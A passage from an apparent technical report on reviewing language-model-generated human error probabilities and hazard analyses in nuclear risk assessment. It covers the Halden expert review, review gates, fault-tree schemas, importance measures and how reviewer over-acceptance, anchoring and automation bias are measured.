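The NRC guidance treats the ranking of human error probabilities (HEPs) as more important than their absolute values. It suggests listing all of them in order and checking for anything out of place, especially where the same action appears in different accidents. If a language model gives a 0.001 probability of failing to start the backup after a simple pump failure, but 0.0008 during a loss of power, when the crew has more alarms to deal with, someone needs to explain why the harder case has the lower number. A sensible order is only limited evidence that the values are right, because they can be consistent with one another and all be too low, as with the causal networks described earlier.

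The probabilities of two operator errors can also look reasonable separately but not together. Suppose the plant's last resort is a fire-water supply that the crew can connect by hand, and a language model gives a 0.01 probability that they fail to connect it. Multiplying this by *h* = 0.001 gives 0.00001 for both errors, which is about the lowest joint probability that is defensible under the guidance. But the same crew would be responding to the same alarms a few minutes later, and if they misread the situation the first time, they may well do so again.

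With such high dependence, the guidance raises the probability of the second error to between 0.1 and 0.5. The joint probability is then 0.0001 to 0.0005, which is 10 to 50 times the product of the two original probabilities. A reviewer who checked the two HEPs on different days, without seeing how the model combines them, could accept both and miss the dependence.

After these checks, the reviewer would probably replace 0.001 with a value near 0.01, widen the range and record the crew's 11 minutes as the main reason. There are reasons to make this independent estimate before seeing the AI-generated value.

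### The Halden review

Hildebrandt and Arigi, at the Institute for Energy Technology in Halden, Norway, gave two experts a whole human reliability analysis to review. They first asked Claude Opus 4.1 to act as a senior reactor operator and write two scenarios for a steam generator tube rupture, in which a tube breaks and reactor coolant leaks into the steam system. One was a straightforward rupture. The other added a stuck-open valve, the loss of instrument air and offsite power, and a smaller crew. They gave the model no plant documents, so it relied only on its training.

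The same language model then analysed both scenarios with IDHEAS-ECA, an NRC method for estimating HEPs, and the experts wrote comments on the result. The paper's acknowledgements list J. Xing and J.Y. Chang as reviewers, who apparently helped write the method. Few organisations could find reviewers so well qualified to spot a misuse of it.

The experts found that the language model had skipped whole steps. IDHEAS-ECA starts with a narrative of the operation and a timeline, followed by an analysis of the tasks, but the model started with a list of failure events. In the two-pump plant, this kind of groundwork revealed the crew's 11 minutes.

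The list divided the work wrongly. It had separate events for diagnosing the rupture, isolating the damaged steam generator, cooling the reactor, lowering its pressure, preventing the steam generator from overfilling, and stopping emergency injection. The experts commented that analysts commonly model cooling and lowering the pressure as one event, because crews go back and forth between them and each affects the other. Preventing overfilling and stopping injection also belong to that event, which would leave three events instead of six. An HEP for lowering the pressure alone would have had no matching event in the risk model.

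The language model also mixed in terms from other methods. It assessed "teamwork" where IDHEAS-ECA has "interteam coordination", which a response to a tube rupture does not normally need. It used codes such as "D1" for failure modes, although in IDHEAS these codes stand for the mental processes behind a function such as detection. It rated some influencing factors "positive", but in this method a factor either has no impact or makes performance worse. An analyst who carried a positive rating into the calculation might reduce an HEP without any basis in the method.

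Other comments concerned what the crew would notice and do. One was that the analysis included warning signs from before the reactor shut down, whereas a PRA typically credits only the cues named in the procedures. Another was that, for stopping emergency injection, the language model left out the possibility that operators would carry out the action wrongly, while the errors of understanding and decision-making it did include were negligible.

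Finally, the analysis listed "dominant failure modes". An expert asked what this meant, since nobody had yet assessed the attributes of the influencing factors or calculated a human error probability (HEP). Without probabilities, there was no basis for calling any failure mode dominant.

Hildebrandt and Arigi concluded that the accident scenarios were technically coherent but that the analysis was unsuitable for safety-critical use. Newer language models may well make fewer of these mistakes. The test had no complete list of errors, so it shows that experts can find many faults but not what share they missed. Because the language model never calculated an HEP, the experts did not have to decide whether a value like 0.001 was right.

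In *Clever Hans in the Loop?* (Iyenghar, 2025), experts corrected parameters for industrial machinery. Each parameter was a required performance level, a grade from a to e for how reliable a safety function must be. The grade depends on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. ChatGPT correctly proposed a d for collisions between driverless transport vehicles and workers. When the experts asked it to reassess the risk with protective measures such as better obstacle detection, it lowered the grade to c, and they changed it back to d. The correction makes sense, because stopping for obstacles was the safety function that the grade was for.

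The final grades matched the reference completely for all four kinds of machine, but this was guaranteed because the experts knew the reference grades and repeated the process until their answers matched. The reference was also open to dispute, since it listed c as adequate for one function of a printing press where the product standard specified d. A reviewer of *h* has no reference value, which makes the task much harder than the one Iyenghar tested.

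### Typed outputs and review gates

*Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis* (Hildebrandt, 2026) proposes to prevent some of these mistakes by giving the language model less freedom. At each step of the method, the model would have to produce a typed output (a small record with fixed fields) instead of an essay. The record for a performance influencing factor, for example, would contain the method's definition, the evidence, the rating, the reasoning, the uncertainty and the reviewer's decision.

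Every claim would carry one of six proposed evidence states: unsupported, source present, analyst judgement required, reviewed and accepted, reviewed and rejected, or not applicable. Stop conditions, such as a missing procedure excerpt or an unsupported rating, would keep the language model from going on to the next step. At a review gate, a person would accept the record, reject it, ask for a source, or mark it as a judgement and give reasons. The inputs to a human error probability (HEP) would stay in draft until a human reliability reviewer accepted them.

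For *h*, the records might look like this partway through the review:

| Item | Entry | Evidence state |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Crew does not start the backup within 25 minutes of the main pump stopping | Reviewed and accepted |
| Base probability | 0.0018, from a simulator table for simple on/off controls | Source present |
| Time the crew needs | 5 minutes, from another plant | Unsupported |
| Stress | Alarm flood possible after the main pump fails | Analyst judgement required |
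| *h* | No value yet | Stopped until a reviewer settles the items above |

The original proposal gave a plausible number and reason, but this version lets the reviewer see immediately that nobody has established how long the crew takes.

These rules would have blocked two of the failures in the Halden test, the missing steps and the premature talk of dominant failure modes. They would not have corrected the division into six events, because the language model could have filled in a record that met the rules for each one. Hildebrandt acknowledges that software can check whether a record contains evidence but not whether the evidence is good enough, and that a completed form can inspire false confidence.

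The proposal is still a design. Its worked example, also about a tube rupture, uses illustrative values. Hildebrandt leaves the question of whether such systems reduce unsupported claims to future research. One suggested test withholds a procedure excerpt that the language model needs, so that the correct output is to report that the excerpt is missing.

SafeTRANS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a similar workflow, in which engineers must approve a system description before a tool proposes any hazards. In a trial on one limited manufacturing case, the tool identified better hazards than an off-the-shelf language model and took less expert effort than the usual workshops, but its list was less complete than one from experts alone. A companion tool suggests values for severity, exposure and probability, but the reported results cover only the hazards.

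### Reviewing a schema before the fault tree

A correct parameter can still produce a wrong result if the model's logic is wrong. In *Using GPT-4 to Generate Failure Logic*, Clegg, Habli and McDermid (2024) described an aircraft's cabin air supply to GPT-4. The aircraft needed both of its air-conditioning packs, so the failure of either should have counted as a failure of the packs. GPT-4 joined the two failures with an AND gate, as if one pack were enough. If each pack fails with probability 0.01, the AND gate gives 0.0001 instead of about 0.02, which is too low by a factor of about 200 even though both parameters are correct.

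Clegg and colleagues, who used GPT-4, typically expected to make 5 to 10 attempts at correcting an analysis, after which it might still need finishing by hand. They found that this worked well as long as the user was confident in their own assessment of the system. GPT-4 is now an old model, but users still need that confidence.

A group at Idaho National Laboratory, different from the one behind EMBRACE, wants engineers to step in earlier. In *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition*, Kim, Souza and colleagues (2026) have a language model first build a schema, an organised list of the plant's functions, configurations, systems, components and failure modes, with human actions where necessary. The model must choose the failure modes from a fixed list. An analyst marks each item for inclusion, exclusion or further review, adds anything missing, and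 corrects the connections. Conversion rules turn the schema into a fault tree only after the analyst has approved it.

This order helps the reviewer because a schema describes how the plant works, so it is easier to compare with a drawing than a tree of failures is. Any operator could confirm a statement like "Cooling needs the main pump or the backup, and the backup needs an operator to start it." If the schema omits the operator, the reviewer can add the operator's action before anyone asks for a value of *h*.

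Kim and colleagues propose testing the resulting trees by comparing their minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of failures that cause the accident, with reference cut sets. The two-pump plant has two reference cut sets: the main pump fails and the backup doesn't start, or the main pump fails and the operator doesn't start the backup. A tree without the operator would contain only the first. It would have a precision of 100 per cent, because its only cut set is correct, but a recall of 50 per cent, because it includes only one of the two reference cut sets.

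Recall counts every cut set equally, so it would be 50 per cent whether *h* was 0.0001 or 0.1, although the omission would matter far more if *h* was 0.1. The comparison also requires a tree that experts have already built, which a new plant won't have. Kim and colleagues have not yet applied the framework to their planned nuclear case studies, so there are no results on how many errors analysts catch in a schema.

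### Deciding which values to check first

A full plant model has far more parameters than anyone can check this thoroughly. The NRC guidance reserves detailed assessment for the human errors that contribute significantly to risk, and analysts can use importance measures to identify them. However, a wrongly low value can make a parameter look less important than it is. As shown earlier, the Fussell-Vesely share of *h* is about 17 per cent at 0.001 but 67 per cent at 0.01.

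Birnbaum importance avoids this problem. It measures how much the total risk changes for a given change in the parameter:

Birnbaum importance of *h* = P(cooling lost if *h* = 1) − P(cooling lost if *h* = 0) = 0.01 − 0.00005 = 0.00995.

An error in *h* changes the probability of losing cooling by 0.00995 times the error, whatever the value of *h*. An error of 0.009, for example, changes it by about 9 in 100,000, the difference between the 6 and 15 in 100,000 calculated at the start.

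In 2000, NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* listed Fussell-Vesely and risk achievement worth as the commonly used measures and Birnbaum as one used occasionally. Risk achievement worth is the factor by which total risk would rise if an event were certain to happen.

| Measure for *h* | If *h* = 0.001 | If *h* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 17% | 67% |
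| Risk achievement worth | 167 | 67 |
| Birnbaum importance | 0.00995 | 0.00995 |

When a failure probability changes, risk achievement worth moves in the opposite direction from Fussell-Vesely importance, so an analyst who uses both has some protection against a value that is too low. Laitonen and Niemelä, in *Analyzing system changes with importance measure pairs*, compare that pair with a second one, Birnbaum importance and the failure probability itself. For reviewing machine-generated values, the second pair has the advantage of keeping the doubtful number separate from the measure of how much it matters.

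Birnbaum importance still depends on the other parameters. In the two-pump plant, the main pump's importance is 0.006 if *h* is 0.001 and 0.015 if *h* is 0.01. When a language model has supplied many of the values, a mistake in one can therefore make another look less important. Politecnico di Milano's *Importance Measures* (2025) also gives independence between components as a condition for a component's Birnbaum importance not to depend on its own reliability.

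Birnbaum importance also does not reflect how uncertain a value is. It is almost the same for *h* and for the backup pump's failure to start, even though the pump may have a record of five failures in 1,000 attempts. A reviewer can include the uncertainty by multiplying the Birnbaum importance by the distance from the entered value to the top of its range. With EMBRACE's error factor, *h* could be as high as 0.007, which would add 6 in 100,000 to the risk. The pump's record is compatible with a probability of up to about 0.0105, which would add 5.5 in 100,000. The two then deserve similar attention, although the pump's Fussell-Vesely share is 83 per cent and the operator's only 17. But with the language model's upper limit of 0.002, *h* would add only 1 in 100,000 and drop down the list. The range used for triage should therefore come from data or an established method, not from the language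 model.

A simpler safeguard is a screening value, a deliberately high HEP used until somebody has assessed the human error in detail. The NRC guidance recommends a value generally no lower than 0.1. Replacing the unreviewed 0.001 with 0.1 raises the operator's share of the risk to about 95 per cent, which makes the parameter hard to overlook. But the pump's share falls from 83 to 4 per cent. The guidance warns against leaving screening values in the model because they can hide other problems in this way.

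Ranking parameters one at a time can also miss an error that many of them share. If a language model has set twenty minor HEPs ten times too low, each may rank near the bottom even though their combined effect is large. A reviewer who works down the list should therefore also check a few values at the bottom.

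## What counts as over-acceptance and how it is measured

Even reviewers who make every check will accept some wrong values, and they are not always at fault. Accepting a wrong value counts as over-acceptance only if the available evidence could have exposed the error. Available evidence includes records that the reviewer did not open but could have obtained in the time allowed, such as a crew's times in a simulator exercise, but not tests that nobody has run.

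The terms for these errors come mostly from aviation, medicine and laboratory tasks. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) applies many of them to the review of nuclear risk assessments, but acknowledges that direct evidence is limited because such uses of AI are still emerging.

### Four reviewers and one value

Suppose again that a language model proposes *h* = 0.001 for the operator in the two-pump plant. The true value is about 0.01, mainly because the crew needs 11 of the 25 minutes it has.

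A reviewer who accepts a value without opening its source, because the number looks ordinary and the explanation is fluent, is showing automation bias. Automation bias means using an automated output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. The reviewer may also be complacent, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes call for. Automation bias describes how someone reached a particular decision, whereas complacency describes how much they check, usually over many decisions. A reviewer who has stopped opening sources because the last fifty values were fine is complacent even if the next value is right. Accepting that value is not over-acceptance, but a later error will probably get through. Stein warns that a review aid with 95 per cent accuracy may do the most harm once its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

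Leaving a source unopened is not always complacent. A check is worth making if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the probability that the value is wrong, *d* the probability that the check would reveal this, *L* the loss avoided and *C* the cost of the check. If *p* is 5 per cent and *d* is 60 per cent, an hour's check pays for itself when catching the error would save more than about 33 hours of work or the equivalent. The operator's error easily justifies that hour, but a parameter that barely affects the accident probability may not.

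Competing work can also reduce checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reports that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. It also proposes a single model for complacency and automation bias, which researchers had typically studied separately.

Another reviewer opens the source, learns about the 11 minutes and estimates 0.01, but enters 0.003 after seeing the language model's 0.001. If nothing in the evidence justifies the change, this is anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their later estimate toward it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, treats anchoring as a facet of automation bias. But anchoring doesn't require automation, since the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman found it with irrelevant numbers in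 the 1970s. Telling this reviewer to check the source would not help, because the reviewer has already done so.

A third reviewer checks the language model's list of ways the operator could fail. The reviewer confirms that using the wrong control and starting the pump too late belong on the list, but does not notice that it omits the crew failing to recognise that the backup is needed. Missing a problem because the machine did not flag it is an omission error, and following wrong machine advice is a commission error. This reviewer makes both, because accepting the incomplete list also means accepting a number that is too low. If the language model had left the operator out of the risk model altogether, there would have been no value to accept, so a count of wrong acceptances would have missed the error.

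Researchers don't agree on how to classify omission errors. Stein and Rosbach and colleagues count both kinds of error as automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency. Under either scheme, the error alone can't establish the cause, since a reviewer may search thoroughly and still overlook a failure mode. It is safer to record what the reviewer missed or accepted, and to name a cause only if there is evidence of how the reviewer worked.

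For the last reviewer, suppose that crews at this plant need only 5 minutes, exercise records show few errors, and operators confirm that the action is easy. The reviewer accepts 0.001. Two years later, a real failure reveals that the alarm stays silent if the main pump slows down gradually, which no drawing or exercise had shown, and analysts raise *h* to 0.01. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, distinguish between judging reliance by its outcome and by the strategy behind it. The accepted value was wrong, but the reviewer's strategy was sound, so this was not over-acceptance. The plant must correct the value, but retraining the reviewer would not help.

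Under-reliance, the opposite of over-acceptance, means rejecting or changing a correct value that the available evidence supported. Suppose the language model correctly proposes 0.01 and a reviewer lowers it to 0.001 out of confidence in the plant's crews. The calculated accident probability falls from 15 to 6 in 100,000, as it would if the reviewer had accepted a wrong 0.001. Distrusting the language model is therefore not always the cautious choice. In an early paper on automation, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation "disuse".

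### Deferring to a more accurate model

If a language model is right more often than the reviewer, accepting everything it proposes may give better results than reviewing its proposals. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) similarly argues that on tasks where AI outperforms people, blind reliance is likely to do about as well as using explanations to evaluate the outputs. On this view, a reviewer can follow a good policy and still accept some wrong parameters.

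Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, put this idea in mathematical form. They define reliance only for cases in which the person's own answer differs from the AI's:

reliance level = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer).

One measure compares a person's level of reliance with that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information. A higher level counts as over-reliance and a lower level as under-reliance.

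Suppose the language model and the reviewer are both right on 75 of 100 parameters, only the language model is right on 15, only the reviewer is right on 5, and both make the same mistake on the remaining 5. A reviewer who always accepts the language model's value gets 90 right, while one who always uses their own estimate gets 80. If the evidence shows who is right in each of the 20 disagreements, a rational reviewer follows the language model in 15 of them and gets 95 right.

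Another reviewer might also follow the language model in 15 disagreements but choose them badly, so that the model is right in 11 and wrong in 4. This reviewer finishes with 87 right values, fewer than blind acceptance would give. The reliance level is 75 per cent, the same as the rational reviewer's, so the reviewer neither over-relies nor under-relies by Guo and colleagues' definition. They call the shortfall of eight values discrimination loss, because it comes from failing to distinguish good advice from bad. Telling this reviewer to trust the language model more, or less, would not address the problem.

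The objection is therefore right about a reviewer who has no means of telling good values from bad. That is why the definition of over-acceptance requires evidence that could have exposed the error. But the objection relies on the language model's average accuracy, and a reviewer can learn something about a particular value. Suppose that 90 per cent of the language model's values are right, and that a serious mismatch with plant records turns up for 5 per cent of right values and 60 per cent of wrong ones. Once the reviewer finds such a mismatch, the probability that the value is right falls to

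(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 43 per cent.

Deferring is no longer sensible, but a reviewer who never looks at the records won't know that.

Nobody has tested the premise against observed error rates for human error probabilities. Even a language model that is right more often could do more damage if its few errors affect the most important parameters. For this reason, Guo and colleagues measure losses by their consequences.

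Where good data show that a language model estimates values better than the reviewers do, perhaps for common pump failures, an organisation could reasonably accept its values without individual review. But it should not then count a reviewer's signature as a safeguard. Fok and Weld similarly doubt that a person provides meaningful oversight when explanations merely induce blind trust in a superior system. They argue that an explanation is useful for a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. A highlighted path through a maze does this well, because anyone can check whether it crosses a wall. A reference to a simulator table is less helpful, because a reviewer can use it to confirm that the number was copied correctly but not that it fits the plant.

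### Acceptance of wrong and right values

Two rates are needed to describe a reviewer's decisions:

acceptance rate for wrong values = wrong values accepted / all wrong values reviewed

rejection rate for right values = right values rejected / all right values reviewed

The raw acceptance rate counts right and wrong values together, so it can hide large differences in reviewers' performance. Suppose three reviewers each check the same 200 values, of which 190 are right and 10 are wrong, and each accepts 190.

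| Reviewer | Right values accepted | Wrong values accepted | Raw acceptance rate | Acceptance rate for wrong values | Rejection rate for right values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 190 | 0 | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| B | 185 | 5 | 95% | 50% | 2.6% |
| C | 180 | 10 | 95% | 100% | 5.3% |

Reviewer A is perfect and Reviewer C has caught nothing, yet both have a raw acceptance rate of 95 per cent. In general,

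raw acceptance rate = (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*) + *ew*,

where *e* is the share of values that are wrong, *r* the rejection rate for right values and *w* the acceptance rate for wrong ones. Even if *e* is known, this leaves one equation with two unknowns. When *e* is 5 per cent, a raw rate of 95 per cent is compatible with any *w* from 0 to 100 per cent. If half the values were wrong, the same raw rate would be alarming, because at least 90 of the 190 accepted values would have to be wrong.

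The acceptance rate for wrong values measures how many errors get past the review, including errors that the reviewer could not have found. The over-acceptance rate excludes those errors, so it measures how well the reviewer used the evidence. Suppose that a reviewer accepts 6 of the 10 wrong values, but no available evidence could have exposed 4 of those 6. The acceptance rate for wrong values is 60 per cent. The reviewer could have found the other 6 errors but accepted 2 of them, so the over-acceptance rate is 33 per cent.

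Both calculations require a reference value and a rule for how far an estimate can be from that value before it counts as wrong. Rosbach and colleagues asked pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, and counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25 per cent as the reference. That threshold matters for a particular DNA test, but under this rule, if the true figure is 26 per cent, an estimate of 90 per cent is correct and an estimate of 24 per cent is wrong. For failure probabilities, it is more natural to set the limit as a ratio, such as counting any estimate within a factor of three of the reference as correct.

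Most studies of reliance avoid this difficulty by using tasks with fixed answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, and in most of them participants chose between categories. Twenty used novices. The formulas apply to risk parameters, but the rates in those experiments may not apply to specialists judging small probabilities.

### Changes from a first answer

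The rates above do not show whether the language model caused an error. A reviewer who accepts a wrong value of 0.001 might have entered 0.001 anyway. Researchers can only tell if they record the reviewer's answer before the reviewer sees the model's advice. They call it a negative consultation when a reviewer changes a correct first answer to a wrong one after seeing wrong advice.

The rate of negative consultations depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose that the language model is wrong on 10 of 200 values. The reviewer's first answer is right on 8 of those 10, and on 152 of the other 190. After seeing the advice, the reviewer changes 4 of the 8 right answers to wrong ones. If the reviewer and the language model gave the same wrong answer on the remaining 2, they disagreed on 46 values in all, and the possible rates are:

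| Denominator | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All values reviewed | 4 / 200 | 2% |
| Values on which the two first disagreed | 4 / 46 | 9% |
| Values on which the reviewer was first right and the language model wrong | 4 / 8 | 50% |

In Rosbach and colleagues' study, pathologists gave in to wrong advice in about 7 per cent of all AI-assisted estimates, not 7 per cent of the estimates where the advice was wrong. Raees and Papangelis's formula for over-reliance divides by initial disagreements instead. For a risk organisation, the 50 per cent is the most informative figure, because it measures how often people abandoned a correct judgement when the AI's advice was wrong.

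One minus that rate is relative self-reliance, the share of such cases in which the reviewer kept the correct answer. Its counterpart, relative AI reliance, is the share of wrong first answers that the reviewer corrected after receiving correct advice. If the reviewer corrects 30 of the 38 wrong answers in this example, relative AI reliance is 79 per cent. The reviewer's final answer agrees with correct advice on 182 of 190 values, or 96 per cent, but on 152 of these the reviewer's first answer was already correct. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of AI explanations, criticises this simpler agreement percentage because it may reflect only that overlap. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, also restrict their measures of appropriate reliance to initial disagreements.

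This restriction excludes some cases of over-acceptance in risk analysis. If the reviewer and the language model both start with 0.001 when the true value is 0.01, no negative consultation can occur. But the reviewer still enters a wrong value, and this is over-acceptance if the crew's 11 minutes are on file. An organisation should therefore report both negative consultations and the acceptance rate for wrong values.

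### Weight of advice

Counting acceptances and rejections also misses the anchored reviewer, who changed 0.001 to 0.003. On paper this reviewer rejected a wrong value, but the replacement is still about three times too low. The weight of advice captures such partial movement. It is the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the final estimate covers. Small probabilities vary by factors of ten, so it makes sense to measure the distance on a logarithmic scale:

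weight of advice = (log *F* − log *I*) / (log *A* − log *I*),

where *I* is the initial estimate, *A* the advice and *F* the final estimate. The expert's initial estimate was 0.01, the language model's value was 0.001, and the final value was 0.00316, or about 0.003. In powers of ten,

weight of advice = (−2.5 − (−2)) / (−3 − (−2)) = 0.5.

(Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down, which would give 2.)

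On an ordinary scale, the same change has a weight of 0.76. If the expert had started at 0.001 and raised the estimate to 0.00316 after advice of 0.01, the ordinary weight would be 0.24. The logarithmic weight is 0.5 in both cases, which better reflects that the expert moved half an order of magnitude toward advice one order of magnitude away.

The accident probability, however, depends on *h* itself and not on its logarithm:

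P(cooling lost) = 0.01 × (0.005 + 0.00316 − 0.005 × 0.00316) ≈ 8 in 100,000.

The expert reviewer's own estimate would have given an accident probability of 15 in 100,000, and the language model's estimate would have given 6 in 100,000. The reviewer gave the language model's estimate half the weight, but the accident probability moved about three-quarters of the way to the language model's result.

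A weight of 0.5 is not necessarily a mistake. As Rosbach and colleagues note, giving well-intentioned, independent advice about half the weight is generally rational. More precisely, if two estimates are independent and neither is biased, the best weight for the advice on a logarithmic scale is

σ*I*² / (σ*I*² + σ*A*²),

where σ*I* and σ*A* are the uncertainties of the initial estimate and the advice. With EMBRACE's error factors of 4 for 0.01 and 7 for 0.001, the weight is 0.34 and the combined estimate is about 0.0046. But the language model's own range, 0.0005 to 0.002, implies an error factor of only 2. A reviewer who believed that range would give the advice a weight of 0.80 and enter 0.0016. False precision can therefore lead even a reviewer who follows the formula to rely too much on the advice.

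In this case the reviewer also knows why the two estimates differ. The language model's value does not account for the crew's 11 minutes, so it is biased and should get little or no weight. Moving to 0.003 looks like anchoring unless the reviewer has a reason for it, such as simulator counts they had not considered before.

The weight of advice has some technical problems too. It is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and it can be negative or greater than one. Researchers often clip such values to fit between zero and one, which can hide extreme reactions. Rosbach and colleagues used a version that always stays within those limits:

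|*F* − *I*| / (|*F* − *A*| + |*F* − *I*|).

This version does not distinguish moving towards the advice from moving away from it. If an expert first estimates 0.01, receives advice of 0.001 from the language model, and reacts against it by raising the estimate to 0.1, the ordinary weight of advice on a logarithmic scale is −1. This version gives 0.33, as if the expert had moved a third of the way towards the model's estimate.

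Ordinary reviews rarely provide the data for any of these calculations, because reviewers don't record their own estimate before seeing the proposed value. Researchers can still measure anchoring by showing different numbers to different groups. For example, they could show 0.001 to half of the reviewers and 0.1 to the other half, and tell everyone that the numbers are random. If the groups' median estimates are 0.003 and 0.03, the medians differ by one power of ten and the numbers shown differ by two, so the pull is 0.5. The reviewers know that the numbers carry no information, so the difference can't be a sensible response to advice.

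## What experiments show about people who check AI outputs

No published experiment seems to apply these measures to engineers reviewing AI-generated risk parameters or hazard analyses. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, calls for such studies with safety engineers. Existing experiments tested pathologists, physicians, pilots and paid online workers. Some of their tasks resemble a risk reviewer's, such as estimating a percentage or comparing a figure with a table in a report, but all the tasks were much shorter than a safety review.

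### Studies in safety engineering

In studies of AI-assisted hazard analysis, experts usually grade the AI's output. Siddique mentions a study in which about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT proposed needed expert correction. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) examines how many machine-generated unsafe actions and loss scenarios a requirements engineer would select as valid. STPA is a hazard analysis method that looks for commands, or missing commands, that could make a system dangerous. When the engineer's choices are the standard of correctness, a lenient engineer makes the language model look better. Researchers can measure how well the engineer spots errors only if they already know which outputs are wrong.

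Siddique offers a theory of what a proper experiment might find. Suppose that an engineer working alone would identify 85 per cent of a system's hazards, and an AI system 65 per cent. An engineer who starts from the AI system's list still has to find the hazards it missed, and four things get in the way. The list frames what counts as a hazard, checking it takes time away from independent search, engineers doubt findings that the AI system did not share, and managers shorten the schedule. Siddique gives these obstacles the multipliers 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.6, so the engineer finds only

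0.85 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 8.6 per cent

of the missed hazards. Together, the engineer and the AI system identify 68 per cent, fewer than the engineer would have found alone.

Siddique acknowledges that nobody has measured these multipliers in safety engineering, and the result depends heavily on them. If all four were 0.9, the pair would find 84.5 per cent and the loss would almost disappear. The theory also assumes that every hazard on the AI system's list is real. It deals with omissions and has no term for a reviewer who accepts *h* = 0.001 when the correct value is 0.01.

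### Average gains and wrong advice

The oldest evidence comes from simulator studies that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in the 1990s, in which pilots followed wrong automated recommendations even when other information contradicted them. According to Stein, some pilots who had said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine because of a false alert did shut it down in the simulator. A reviewer's statement that they always open the source is therefore weak evidence that they do.

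Medical researchers later measured the effect by deliberately giving people wrong advice. In a study of heart traces that Stein cites, residents' diagnostic accuracy fell from 57 to 48 per cent when the researchers made the computer's readings inaccurate. In the best-known trial, Jabbour and colleagues gave written cases to clinicians in 13 American states in 2023. Stein reports that accurate AI advice raised diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased advice lowered it by 11.3 points. When the biased advice came with explanations, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

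With gains and losses of this size, an AI system can improve the average and still do considerable harm. If a share *e* of the cases comes with biased advice, accuracy changes by

(1 − *e*) × 2.9 − *e* × 11.3

percentage points, taking the smaller gain. The result is positive as long as *e* is below about 20 per cent. With biased advice in one case out of six, average accuracy would still rise by half a point. This is only a rough guide, since people may react differently when wrong advice is rarer, but it explains why a trial that reports just the average can't settle whether reviewers catch errors.

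Many trials with language models report averages. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, summarise three of them. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2025 trial, physicians who used GPT-4 scored higher on decisions about patient care but took longer. A 2026 trial found better diagnoses with AI help than with conventional resources. Stein cites a 2025 trial on chest pain, in which GPT-4's help raised physicians' accuracy from 47 to 65 per cent for one group of patients and from 63 to 80 per cent for another. Physicians can clearly benefit from a language model's advice, but these averages don't show how often they followed it when it was wrong.

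Bokov and colleagues also point out that the explanations in Jabbour's trial were visual, whereas a language model's explanations are written in prose. They cite a 2023 study in which explanations written by a language model made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained errors. A machine-generated value for *h* usually comes with a written explanation too.

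Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared how AI help affected people's accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong. They selected 191 questions on which GPT-5-mini had low confidence, on subjects from graduate-level science to deception in conversations. The help given to online participants was GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions kept for testing, people were right 28.4 per cent of the time without help and 38.3 per cent with it, slightly above GPT-5-mini's own 37.7 per cent. Help raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points where GPT-5-mini was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, but the smaller gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.213). About two-thirds of the overall improvement therefore came from questions that GPT-5-mini had answered correctly.

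Xu and colleagues interpret this as overreliance, which may be too strong. Participants did not get worse where the language model was wrong, and a significant gain and a non-significant one may not differ significantly. The behaviour they describe is more persuasive evidence of overreliance. Participants tended to anchor on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was right, and on tedious questions they used a suggestion as a shortcut instead of checking it. The 5.3 points are the relevant figure for judging whether a reviewer will act as a safeguard, because a safeguard is only needed when a value is wrong.

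Rosbach and colleagues found that people's average error fell when they saw a program's predictions, but that they also changed some correct judgements to wrong ones. Their 28 participants, 25 of them pathologists, estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later they repeated the task with predictions from an image-recognition program, about half of which were highly accurate while the rest had substantial errors. Average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when participants had only ten seconds per image. But participants also switched to the program's side of the 25 per cent threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches were wrong.

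Both results can be true because a more accurate estimate may still fall on the wrong side of a threshold. Suppose the true share is 20 per cent, and a pathologist first estimates 5 but changes the estimate to 27 after seeing the program's prediction of 30. The error falls from 15 points to 7, but the pathologist now places the sample above the threshold when it belongs below. A risk analyst faces the same problem when a parameter determines whether a plant meets a safety limit.

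The 38 wrong switches are the 7 per cent of AI-assisted estimates mentioned earlier. Clinical studies of older systems found rates of 6 to 11 per cent. The program's true effect may be smaller than 7 per cent, because nobody in the experiment repeated the task without the program. Pathologists are known to vary a good deal on this task, so some of the 38 switches might have happened anyway.

### How strongly a number pulls

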